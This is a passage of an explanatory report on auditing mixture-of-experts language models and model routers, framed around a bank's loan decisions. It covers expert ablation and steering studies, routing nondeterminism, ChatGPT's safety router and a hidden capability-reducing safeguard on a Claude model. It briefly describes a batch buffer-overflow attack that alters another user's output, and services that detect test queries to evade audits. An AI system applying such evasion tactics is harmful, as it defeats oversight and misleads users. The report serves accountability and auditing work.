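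Narrow paths are also less surprising given how many are possible. With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, possible paths. If similar hidden states get similar scores, as Wang and colleagues argue, tokens that share all nine top experts are likely to have much in common. An auditor would have far more paths than experts to name. The analysis also records only the top expert in each layer, although gpt-oss-20b runs four.

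### How much the findings conflict

The studies measure different things, so some of the disagreement is only apparent.

| Study | What it tries to name | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbst and colleagues | Experts | Passages with the strongest outputs | Most one-sentence labels score above 0.8 |
| Lasy and colleagues | Experts | Features that lead the router to choose an expert | 20 features fall into about 11 clusters |
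| Zhuo and colleagues | Experts | Features in the layer's output | One or two experts dominate most features |
| Zhou and colleagues | Neurons | Largest contributions for each type of text | Specialised neurons sit in mixed experts |
| Ye and colleagues | Paths | Tokens with the same sequence of top experts | Groups share a meaning across languages |

An expert whose neurons each track a single concept can still receive many kinds of input. Each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768 neurons, so it could have hundreds of unrelated jobs even if each neuron tracked only one concept. Lasy and colleagues make a similar point about earlier research on small models, where experts stored their features separately but the router could still send them several kinds of input.

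An expert can also have a narrow effect while receiving a broad mix of tokens. Herbst and colleagues measured how far each expert's tokens differed from its layer's average, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the vocabulary divided into 5,000 groups, the bracket-closing expert scored only 0.07 for the tokens it received but 0.35 for the tokens it made more likely. "Closes LaTeX brackets" may therefore describe what this expert does well without explaining much about why the router chose it.

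The Java expert is harder to reconcile with the finding of eleven clusters. The difference might come from looking at outputs instead of inputs, or from using different models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer, while OLMoE has 64 and gpt-oss-20b has 32, so its experts may have narrower jobs. The labels by Herbst and colleagues also scored highest on Qwen3-30B-A3B, often above 0.9. But Lasy and colleagues didn't test that model, and it was the only one Zhuo and colleagues tested.

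### What a common test would look like

A fair comparison would apply every method to the same models and the same text. It would sample tokens at random from everything an expert processed, so that a label couldn't score well by describing only the strongest outputs. Every explanation would have the same word limit, since a long list of topics can cover more than a sentence can. Each would get one score for predicting when an expert runs and another for predicting what it adds to the output, with larger contributions counting for more. Researchers could compare both scores with those of an explanation written for a different expert, to see how well a vague description can do.

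For paths, the test should also report what share of new tokens follow a path that already has a label. A correct label for a path that 12 in 10 million tokens follow is little help to an auditor with a new loan file.

If experts have fine-grained tasks, a one-sentence description should predict most of what an expert adds, and further sentences should help little. If experts have superposed jobs, prediction scores should keep rising as the description lists more topics. If paths are the better unit, descriptions of common paths should predict more about new tokens than descriptions of experts with the same number of words.

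## What changes when experts are removed or forced

A routing log for the loan file might show that expert 2 ran on every token about missed payments. Expert 2 may still not have influenced the answer, because its output may have been tiny or other experts may have supplied the same information. To find out what an expert contributes, an auditor has to remove the expert or force the model to use it, and see what changes.

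As with the bank's credit models, the result depends on how the auditor removes the expert. In the earlier example of a layer with four experts, the router gave expert 1 a weight of 0.73 and expert 2 a weight of 0.27, and the layer's output was 1.54. If the auditor sets expert 2's output to zero, the layer returns 0.73. If the auditor also scales expert 1's weight up to 1, it returns 1.00. If the auditor instead blocks expert 2 and reruns the routing, expert 3 replaces it and the layer returns −0.59. Published studies remove experts in different ways, so their results aren't always comparable.

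### Sixty tests of usage statistics

Developers often shrink a model by removing the experts it uses least, assuming that an expert's use reflects its importance. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested this assumption with four statistics: how often an expert runs, the average weight the router gives it when it runs, the size of its activations, and how much those activations vary. They examined five layers in each of three models (OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite), for a total of 60 tests.

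Each test used 200 tokens. For each token, the researchers ranked the experts that had run by one of the statistics, set the top-ranked expert's output to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Then they did the same with the bottom-ranked expert. If the statistic is a good guide to how much an expert matters, removing the top-ranked expert should worsen the prediction more than removing the bottom-ranked one.

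None of the statistics reliably predicted which expert mattered. The average difference in harm was never more than 0.23 standard deviations, and no test met the paper's criteria for significance. The paper attributes the mixture of positive and negative differences to noise, but 44 of the 60 differences were in the expected direction, including 14 of the 15 for activation size. So there may be a relationship, but it would be far too weak to show which expert mattered for a particular token.

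They also ranked the experts by the weight the router gave them on the token itself. This ranking predicted the harm only in OLMoE's last layer, where the difference was 0.231 standard deviations. They cite this result as evidence that their tests could detect a real effect, but they had dismissed a difference of 0.222 in Qwen1.5-MoE because it failed a second significance test. The OLMoE result would also fail that test if they applied the corrected threshold.

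### Removing seven experts out of eight

Engmann and colleagues also removed up to seven of the eight experts that OLMoE runs on each token, in one layer at a time, starting with the highest-weighted. They measured the damage as the increase in the model's loss, in nats. The loss on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. An increase of 0.083 nats multiplies p by 0.92, for example lowering it from 50% to 46%.

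In the five layers tested between 0 and 9, removing seven experts raised the average loss by at most 0.083 nats. In layer 15, the last one, removing two raised it by 0.155 nats, and removing seven raised it by 0.431, equivalent to the probability of the correct token falling from 50% to 32.5%.

A few tokens changed much more than the averages suggest. Even in layer 15, the median increase in loss was below 0.02 nats, but for one token in twenty the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats, which means the probability of the right token fell to a fourteenth of its former value or less. In layer 9, the probability at least halved for one token in twenty. A bank's auditor may care most about the token where the model writes "approve" or "refuse", and that token could be one of the few that changed a lot.

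Engmann and colleagues conclude that developers can prune experts successfully because removing nearly any of them is harmless in the early layers, not because usage statistics identify the dispensable ones. This is plausible, but they removed experts from one layer at one token. Pruning removes experts for all text, often from many layers, and developers usually retrain the model afterwards.

### Interchangeable experts

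*UniPool* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) kept all the experts but replaced the router with random selection, one layer at a time, in the deeper half of three models. Average accuracy on five tasks fell by only 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points. This partly fits with Yoon and colleagues' finding that the router's choices are a poor guide to the best experts for difficult tokens, though not for easy ones.

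Random selection did little harm in deep layers, while removing experts did the most harm in OLMoE's last layer. Random selection still runs the layer's full number of experts, so these results could both hold if deep experts are similar enough to replace one another but the model still needs several of them. *Does a Global Perspective Help Prune Sparse MoEs Elegantly?* (2026) found that experts in later layers tend to be more alike than those in earlier ones, which supports this explanation. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) reports that the experts' outputs in a layer effectively vary in at most 65% as many dimensions as there are experts. However, none of Huang and colleagues' three models was OLMoE, so the difference could also come from the models.

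Removing experts one at a time can hide the importance of redundant ones. Suppose two experts both supply the information that a payment was late. Removing either one changes nothing, so the test gives both zero importance, just as leave-one-out gave zero credit to all three of the bank's models when they voted unanimously. *Redundancy Meets Synergy* (2026) warns that developers who score experts separately can discard some that look negligible alone but are indispensable in combination.

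A few experts have no substitute. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 89.6% to 42.4%. When they removed random experts instead, the model scored 89.8%.

Removing these three experts lowered the mathematics score because they support a general mechanism that mathematics also depends on, so an auditor would be wrong to label them mathematics experts. The model's general knowledge score also fell, from 77.8% to 56.0%. Su and colleagues traced the damage to a few extremely large values that the three experts add to the hidden states in early layers. Later layers depend on these values to form attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a large share of the model's attention regardless of their meaning. Without the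 three experts, the sinks collapse and attention is disrupted throughout the model.

### Forcing a token onto a path

Removing an expert tests whether the model needs it, while forcing the model to use it tests how it can affect the output. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) forced tokens onto whole expert paths in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They built on Ye and colleagues' finding that colons in code and in clock times follow different paths. To build a path, they ran several examples through the model and noted the most common top expert in each layer. They then added 8 to that expert's score in each layer they steered, which was enough to get it selected, and let the router choose the other seven experts. For comparison, they did the same with a random expert in each layer.

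Forcing a colon in Python code onto the clock-time path raised the share of digits in the model's output from 0.09 to 0.79, while forcing it onto a random path gave 0.02. After "y:", for instance, the model wrote "188108824081" instead of its usual data type. That isn't a time, so the path's effect seems closer to "write digits" than "write a clock time".

The religion path had a much weaker effect. Athmaram and colleagues built it from Chinese religious words and used it while the model continued 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". English religious words became 7.1 times as likely as with a random path, but their probability rose only from 0.12% to 0.83%, and the text hardly changed. Since the two languages share no tokens here, the path must carry some meaning beyond the Chinese words themselves. The effect may also be smaller than sevenfold, because random paths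 seem to make religious words less likely than usual. In a related test, the unmodified model gave them a probability of 0.29%, which would make the increase about threefold.

The effect may have been larger for digits because each digit makes another more likely. Forcing the path for only the first four tokens still raised the share of digits to 0.60. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that religious words don't reinforce themselves in this way, but haven't tested this directly.

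The results also cast doubt on the paths' topic labels. Of nine topics, only the religion and money paths had a strong effect, and the law path had a weak one. The path labeled "nature" made religious words more likely and nature words less likely.

Forcing an expert also gives it an unusually high weight. The router's top-ranked expert normally gets about 42% of the weight, but the added 8 points raised this to about 96%. When the researchers set the religion experts' weight near the normal level, religious words were still 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model, although a second list of religious words showed no significant increase. The effect disappeared at an equal share of 12.5%. Random experts had no such effect at any weight, so which expert runs does matter, but the strong results come from weights the model would rarely use on its own.

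The results varied widely across four models:

| Model | Experts run per token | Topics with their own path | Probability of religious words, relative to a random path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6 of 6 | 7.1 times |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 6 of 6 | 1.3 times |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 3 of 6 | 3.2 times |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 5 of 6 | 0.2 times |

Athmaram and colleagues say that steering works better in models where topics have distinct paths, but the table doesn't support this. Steering did almost nothing in OLMoE, where every topic has its own path, and worked fairly well in Qwen1.5-MoE, where only half the topics do.

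Part of the difference comes from how the two models weight their experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B rescales the chosen experts' weights to add up to 1, but OLMoE doesn't, so the same intervention more than doubled the total weight of OLMoE's experts. The clock-time path had no effect on OLMoE's output until the researchers held the total at its normal level. The share of digits then rose from 0.04 to 0.28, but only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time.

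Finally, they removed one expert from a path at a point where the model had selected it without being forced. Across 64 prompts per topic, this did not reliably harm the model's output on the topic more than removing a comparable expert from outside the path. The clock-time test could hardly have shown any harm, since the model already assigned its answer a probability of 99.98%. For religion, the model may not have needed the expert, or other experts may have compensated.

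Removing a single expert can have a selective effect when experts are very simple. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) studies small models with 1,024 experts per layer. Each expert detects one pattern in the hidden state and adds one fixed direction to it. Blocking one expert made words about time 34% less likely, and blocking another made place names 23% less likely, while blocking random experts changed nothing. Blocking two other experts, for numbers and linking words, had almost no effect because they rarely ran on the test prompts. The models have about 80 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the result would hold in models hundreds of times larger.

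### Removing neurons instead of experts

Zhou and colleagues found that the neurons for each type of text are spread over experts that also process other types. In every layer of six models, they zeroed the 10% of neurons that contributed most to one type of text. With the neurons for code zeroed, no model scored above 0.4% on either of two programming tests. The intact Qwen3-30B-A3B had scored 87% and 88%. With the neurons for mathematics zeroed, no model scored above 1.1% on school problems or 7.6% on harder ones. Zeroing a random 10% of neurons never lowered a score by more than 16 points.

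This contrasts sharply with Athmaram and colleagues' result, but the two interventions differ greatly in size. Athmaram and colleagues removed a single expert in one layer, while Zhou and colleagues removed a tenth of the neurons in every layer. Zhou and colleagues also tested each damaged model only on tasks that matched its missing neurons. Their results show that the models need these neurons for programming, but don't show whether other tasks depend on them too. Some of the neurons may support general mechanisms, as Su and colleagues' three experts do.

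Two newer Qwen models lost only 7 to 9 points on Chinese exams when the researchers removed the top 10% of neurons for ordinary Chinese text, which is some evidence against a general breakdown. But a damaged model may still be able to answer multiple-choice questions even when it can no longer write a working program.

Removing neurons can even raise a model's score without adding to its knowledge. When Qwen1.5-MoE lost neurons associated with medical multiple-choice questions, its accuracy on a set of 500 medical questions rose from 14.6% to 46.4%. The score rose because the intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the questions, while the damaged one mostly answered yes or no.

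Redundancy among neurons also runs out suddenly. When Zhou and colleagues removed a random 10% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's neurons, its four scores in programming and mathematics fell by less than 4 points. When they removed a random 25%, three of the four scores dropped below 1%. An auditor who saw only the results at 10% would have had little warning of the drop at 25%.

An expert's importance can also be concentrated in a few of its neurons. *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) reports that when removing a whole expert noticeably raised a model's loss, restoring a small fraction of the expert's neurons could reverse much of the increase.

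Those neurons can change while the experts appear stable. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of OLMoE saved at different points in its initial training. From one version to the next, the ranking of experts by importance had a typical correlation of 0.99. But the ranking of individual neurons had a correlation of only 0.34 between the first version and the last, and neurons often changed rank even when the routing barely changed. An auditor who monitored only the routing during training would have missed these changes.

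### Experts for other languages and single facts

Usage records may be more informative when researchers compare two kinds of text instead of averaging over all text. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models route different languages to similar experts in the middle layers, and that a model usually understands a language better when it routes that language more like English in those layers. To test whether similar routing helps, the researchers picked experts that ran much more often on English mathematics problems than on ordinary English text. They then made the router favour those experts in the middle layers while three models solved problems in ten other languages.

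Average accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 68.9% to 71.5% in gpt-oss-20b. Accuracy on medical questions rose by 0.7 to 1.0 points. Results varied by language, with gpt-oss-20b gaining 9.6 points in Swahili and Qwen3-30B-A3B losing 4.4 in Thai. The researchers adjusted the strength of the intervention and the number of experts for each model, so part of these small gains may come from choosing settings that happened to work. Still, the same approach made the models worse outside the middle layers, and switching experts off never helped. This supports the idea that the middle layers contain experts that are useful in many languages but that models don't always use.

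Differences in a model's answers across languages can also help to locate a single fact within the model. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) asked two models the same questions in up to 42 languages. One question was which species people usually credit with the first stone tools. A model often knew the answer in some languages but not in others. For each question, the researchers looked for experts that had more weight when the answer was right than when it was wrong. They left out the first and last layers and experts that were prominent for many different questions, and kept at most 25 of the remaining experts.

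They then blocked these experts, letting the router choose replacements, and asked the question again. GLM-4.5-Air, with about 20 of its 5,760 experts blocked, lost 48.0% of the answers it had previously got right. Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about 17 of 6,144 blocked, lost 35.5%. The models lost only 5.0% and 4.4%, respectively, when random sets of the same size were blocked, and 7.3% and 7.4% when the experts for a different question were blocked, so the effect was largely specific to the fact being asked about.

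More than half of the correct answers stayed correct when the experts were blocked. Some of the chosen experts may have been irrelevant, but 3% to 4% of wrong answers also became right, which suggests that the models could reach the answer by other routes. The method was much less effective for facts that a model knew reliably, meaning it had been right in more than 80% of the languages, perhaps because the model stores well-known facts in more places.

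Encouraging the router to choose the same experts in the other languages didn't help the models answer. The experts seem to need information from earlier layers that is missing when the model gets the question wrong. A model can therefore need a group of experts to recall a fact even though those experts aren't enough on their own.

### Testing the bank's model

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a bank's language model uses an applicant's nationality. The auditor blocks an expert labeled as responding to country names, and every decision stays the same. The model may not use nationality, another expert may have supplied the same information, or the relevant neurons may be scattered across dozens of experts with other labels.

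In a better test, the auditor would start with pairs of loan files that differ only in nationality, find the experts and neurons whose activity differs most between the paired files, and remove them as a group. The auditor would then compare the effect with that of removing a random group of the same size and a group chosen for another fact, such as the applicant's job. The test should also include unrelated tasks, to check that the removal hasn't broken the model, and the auditor should report which decisions changed as well as the average effect.

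Even then, if no decision changes, the model may have used nationality through a route the auditor didn't block. A simpler way to find out whether nationality affects the decision is to change the nationality in the file and run the model again. The auditor needs to intervene on the experts only to learn how the model uses that information.

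## Finding out which model or expert produced an answer

An auditor who blocks an expert and reruns a loan file can't be sure that the model would otherwise have used the same experts as before. A router gives the same scores to the same hidden state, but the hidden state can differ slightly between runs, and some systems don't let every token use the experts the router chose for it. Unless someone recorded which experts produced an old answer, the auditor may be unable to identify them.

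### The same file, different experts

A company that serves a language model usually processes many customers' requests together, in a batch. Some systems limit how many tokens each expert can take from a batch:

capacity = c · kT / N

T is the number of tokens in the batch, k is the number of experts per token, N is the number of experts in the layer, and c is a safety margin such as 1.25. With 1,000 tokens and 8 of 64 experts per token, an equal share is 125 tokens per expert and the capacity is 156. If the router picks the same expert for 200 tokens, that expert does not process 44 of them. What other customers sent at the same moment can affect whether a token from the loan file is among the 44.

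Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues point out in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) that such a model gives repeatable results only for a whole batch, not for a single text. In *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024), Hayes, Shumailov and Yona showed in a small experiment that an attacker could exploit this to change the model's output for another user whose text is in the same batch. Some models don't have this problem; DeepSeek-V3's developers, for example, report that it never drops tokens.

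Rounding can also change which experts run. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it gets 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem, and their software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Near ties between experts are common, so a tiny rounding error in one layer can change which experts run there and in later layers.

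In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab (2025) sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to a large Qwen MoE model that always picked the most likely next token. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". When the researchers used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The researchers compared only the answers, so the test doesn't show how many of the differences involved a change of expert.

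Repeatable answers take longer to produce. In a test on a small model not divided into experts, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 42 seconds with software that makes answers repeatable. SGLang's developers, who make a popular program for serving models, later reported an average slowdown of about 34%. A bank could accept that slowdown for loan decisions, but a company with millions of users has a strong reason not to.

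Expert choices also change when two programs run the same model. This happens in reinforcement learning, where a serving program writes the model's answers and a training program processes them again to update the model. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two programs on Qwen3-30B-A3B in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*. Routers chose different experts for the same token about 10% of the time. Because the model has 48 layers, 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer.

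To fix this, they recorded the serving program's routing choices and made the training program reuse them. This roughly halved the mismatch between the two programs' predictions, bringing it close to that of an undivided model. The developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 also reuse recorded routes in training.

An auditor could use the same kind of record. Recording the choice of 8 experts in each of 48 layers, at one byte per choice, takes 384 bytes per token, or 384 kilobytes for a 1,000-token loan file. That is about a hundred times the size of the text, but smaller than many photographs. A bank could easily store the record for each loan decision if it ran the model itself or if the company serving the model agreed to share it.

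### How a model router decides

The record for a model router is much shorter, because one line can name the model that answered. Explaining the choice takes more information. A router that weighs difficulty against cost might pick the model with the highest value of

q̂ₖ(x) − λcₖ

Here q̂ₖ(x) is the router's estimate of the chance that model k will answer request x well, cₖ is the model's cost, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose a small model has an estimated chance of 0.80 and costs 1 cent, while a large one has a chance of 0.90 and costs 10 cents. With λ at 0.01, the values are 0.79 and 0.80, so the large model answers. With λ at 0.02, they are 0.78 and 0.70, so the small model answers. An auditor who knows only how difficult the request was can't explain why a different model answered the same request.

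The estimates usually come from another trained model. In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained routers on people's preferences between pairs of answers, which in some tests cut costs by more than half without losing quality. Other systems try a cheap model first and pass the request to a more expensive one if a checker rates the answer poorly. A complete log must then also include the rejected answer and its rating.

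Commercial routers let customers set these priorities. *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (Mills, 2026) lists cost, speed, performance and which providers a company trusts with its data. One such service, OpenRouter, offered 400 models and had 8 million users in May 2026. A bank using such a service would have to record its own settings along with the model's name, because changing them later could send an identical loan file to a different model.

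Routers can also choose a model based on risk. A classifier, usually a smaller AI system, checks the request for a dangerous or sensitive subject. If it finds one, the system switches to a model that is less capable in that subject or handles it more carefully. The user may get a different model without ever seeing the classifier's decision.

### ChatGPT's router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the router had stopped working for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Users had noticed the worse answers, but ChatGPT didn't show them which model had produced them.

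OpenAI soon added manual "Fast" and "Thinking" modes alongside "Auto". The Decoder reported that users could also hover over the Regenerate button to see which model had written an answer. This mostly solved the problem of tracing answers to ordinary questions, but it didn't explain why the router had chosen that model.

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that the router would also send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI's reason was that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. Later that month, users found that ChatGPT was switching models during emotional conversations. According to *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, technical data from the service showed messages going to an undocumented model called "gpt-5-chat-safety".

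Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router. He said it switched models for single messages and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). But The Decoder noted that users got no notice of the switch, so they had to suspect one before they would think to ask. OpenAI also changed where the router sent sensitive messages, so someone who knew only September's policy would have guessed the wrong model. By October, those from users of Auto or a non-reasoning model went to GPT-5 Instant, a fast model, so that users would get help sooner.

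OpenAI has since dropped much of its automatic routing by difficulty. In December 2025 it stopped automatically switching users of the free plan and the cheap Go plan to reasoning, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported. The Decoder found that by the time of GPT-5.4, paying users had to look for Auto in a "Configure" menu.

Today the user's settings and plan mostly determine the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, paying users choose how long the model should think, from Instant to Pro. Some automatic choices remain:

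- A user who reaches a usage limit may continue with another model. On the $200 plan, for example, ChatGPT switches from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 Thinking at the weekly limit.
- On the Business plan, a setting controls whether ChatGPT adds thinking time by itself when the user has chosen Instant.
- Some biology and cybersecurity requests go through extra checks. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that these can delay an answer or withhold it.

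The help page doesn't mention rerouting for emotional conversations, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT still does this. The default model for free users is GPT-5.6 Luna according to the help page, but GPT-6 Luna according to OpenAI's release notes for October 7, 2026. A gradual rollout might explain the difference, but a free user couldn't rely on either page to find out which model had answered on a particular day.

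### What Fable 5's invisible safeguard did

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time. Anthropic said in its launch post that classifiers would look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (training a competing model on Claude's outputs). An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer these requests instead, and users would get a notice. Anthropic expected this to affect fewer than 5% of sessions.

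The launch post didn't mention a further safeguard, which Anthropic described only in the system card, a 319-page report on the model. It applied to requests that could help people build leading language models, such as work on large training systems or AI chips. Willison (2026) quotes the original passage. For these requests, Fable 5 would not fall back to another model and users would not get a notice. Instead, Anthropic would make Fable 5 itself less effective. The passage lists three methods:

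- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives.
- **Steering vectors** are fixed lists of numbers that the system adds to the hidden states to push the model towards or away from some behaviour.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small set of extra or adjusted parameters, which the system can switch on when needed.

The list begins with "such as", so it doesn't show which method Anthropic used on a given request or how much worse the answers became. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) confirms that the safeguard involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". It also reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in the model, but that the launched version didn't increase those signs.

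In the ChatGPT case, the system swapped one model for another, so an accurate model name would have revealed the change. Here, Fable 5 did write the answer, so its name would have been accurate but still misleading. A useful log would also have to record any changes the operator made to the prompt, the hidden states or the parameters.

Anthropic argued for the restriction on the grounds that Claude might speed up other developers who were building equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a contractual ban does little to stop those most willing to break it. Anthropic also acknowledged it was uncertain how serious the risk was.

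The original passage gives less reason for hiding the restriction. Secrecy would plausibly make it harder to evade, since people who see a block know which requests to reword. But secrecy also harms anyone the classifier flags by mistake. A student whose training code kept failing might blame the idea behind it, and a researcher comparing models might unknowingly publish a score for a weakened Fable 5. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, but didn't say how much of that traffic would be flagged by mistake.

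Researchers objected strongly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes critics' concern that the restrictions, and especially the secrecy, would hinder academic work. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters, even if they were frustrating, and mainly criticized the hidden safeguard. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that the hidden safeguard also conflicted with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, under which Claude should make clear when it isn't helping as well as it can.

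Anthropic reversed the decision the day after the launch. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. This settled the complaint about secrecy but left the restriction in place. Fortune reported that Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, had argued that everyone except the leading lab should be able to use that lab's best model for AI research. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

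### What Anthropic discloses now

Claude's apps now notify users when the model changes and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, flagged requests currently go to Opus 5 if they involve biology, chemistry or AI development, and to Opus 4.8 if they involve offensive cybersecurity. Users can turn off automatic switching, but a flagged request then pauses the conversation. The classifiers that flag requests check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't write may trigger a switch.

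Companies that build on Claude get a more detailed record. A refusal comes with a category, such as "frontier_llm" for AI development, though the category can be blank. If the company has turned on fallbacks, the response names the model that answered and lists every attempt. The UK AI Security Institute's testing software uses this feature and, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, records which model produced each output.

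The record is easy to misread, however. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes two cases that could catch out a bank:

- If Fable 5 stops partway through an answer that the bank is receiving word by word, another model can continue from the partial text. The start of the response still names Fable 5, although two models wrote the answer.
- After a fallback, the system may send later messages in the conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. These responses contain no fallback marker, because Fable 5 never refused them. The bank has to check the model's name and the list of attempts.

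Anthropic can also change the default fallbacks, and it doesn't list them in its Models API, which gives programs details of each model. A bank that wants to control which models can answer can name up to three fallbacks of its own instead. In either case, the category gives only a broad reason for the refusal and doesn't show which words in the loan file set off the classifier. The classifier is itself a trained model that someone would need to explain.

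### Testing a service from outside

If an operator doesn't disclose which model produced an answer, the easiest test is to ask the model for its name. But a model can repeat a name from its instructions or training data, so the name it gives is only as reliable as the information the operator gave it.

Statistical tests are a better way to find out which model produced an answer. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers from a service and from a trusted copy of the model it claimed to run, then tested whether the two sets could plausibly come from the same source. With an average of ten answers per prompt, their best test detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time. They also tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from the original's. Some of those services may have compressed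 the model to save money or used different settings, so the result doesn't prove they were dishonest.

The test needs a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders can get for Llama but not for Fable 5 or GPT-6. They could still compare a closed model's answers from week to week, but this would show only that something had changed.

Occasional switching is much harder to detect. If a service sends a share s of requests to another model, its answers come from the mixture

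(1 − s)P + sQ

where P is the distribution of answers from the promised model and Q is that of the substitute. The mixture differs from P by only s times as much as Q does, and a test of this kind needs roughly 1/s² times as many samples to detect it. For one request in ten, that means 100 times as many. For the 0.03% of traffic that Fable 5's invisible safeguard affected, it means about 11 million times as many.

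A tester who knows what triggers the switch can avoid the problem by sending only requests that trigger it. For Fable 5, the tester could use matched programming tasks, some about AI training and some not. But if the model did worse on the AI tasks, they might simply be harder. Some triggers may also depend on a whole conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates for detecting signs of risk that emerge over time, and a test made of single messages would miss any response to those signs.

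Operators can also try to defeat the tests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) considered services that answer some questions at random with a substitute model, or that recognise test questions and send those to the real model. They found that tests based only on the text of answers had serious limits against these tactics. Tests that use the probabilities the model assigns to its words are stronger, but many services don't share those probabilities.

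In the two well-known cases of switching, the public learned about ChatGPT's safety router from technical data and about Fable 5's safeguard from a description Anthropic published. Forethought warns that a company could apply an undisclosed change to a single demographic group or even one person, and that it would be very hard for anyone else to find out.

### What a signed record would add

An operator could attach a digitally signed record to each response. The record might contain the model's version, the router's decision, any changes to the prompt or the model, and hashes of the request and the answer, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the data. The bank could later prove what the operator had told it, and the operator couldn't quietly rewrite the record after a complaint.

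But a signature proves only who made a statement, so an operator could sign a record that names Fable 5 and omits a steering vector. Cai and colleagues suggest using secure hardware, in which the chip measures the software and model it has loaded and signs the result. The bank would then have to trust the chip's maker instead of the operator. Even so, if the approved software can switch on a steering vector for certain requests, the signed measurement will be the same whether or not it did. An independent inspector would have to read the software, or the record would have to include each time a vector was switched on.

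For the nearer term, Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to make undisclosed changes of this kind and publish a "system spec" covering the whole service, not just the model. Employees could then report violations, and outside verification could follow later. A pledge is weaker than a measurement by secure hardware, but it would cover changes that a list of model names leaves out.

Suppose a rejected applicant asks the bank which model assessed their file. If the service's operator logged and disclosed which model it used, the bank can look up the answer. Otherwise the bank can only run tests, and even a successful test would show how often the service uses another model, not whether it did so for this applicant.

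## Whether checks on the parts hold for the whole

A bank that knows which models took part in a decision may want to rely on tests that each model has already passed. Whether those results hold for the whole system depends on what the tests measured and how the system combines the models.

Some properties carry over exactly. If each member i gives groups A and B the same mean score, mᵢ, then an ensemble with fixed weights does too:

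mean of F in group A = Σᵢ wᵢ mᵢ = mean of F in group B

But a bank can lend to two groups at different rates even if their mean scores are equal. If everyone in group A scores 0.5, while half of group B score 0.3 and half 0.7, both groups have a mean of 0.5. If the bank lends to applicants who score at least 0.5, it lends to everyone in group A but only half of group B.

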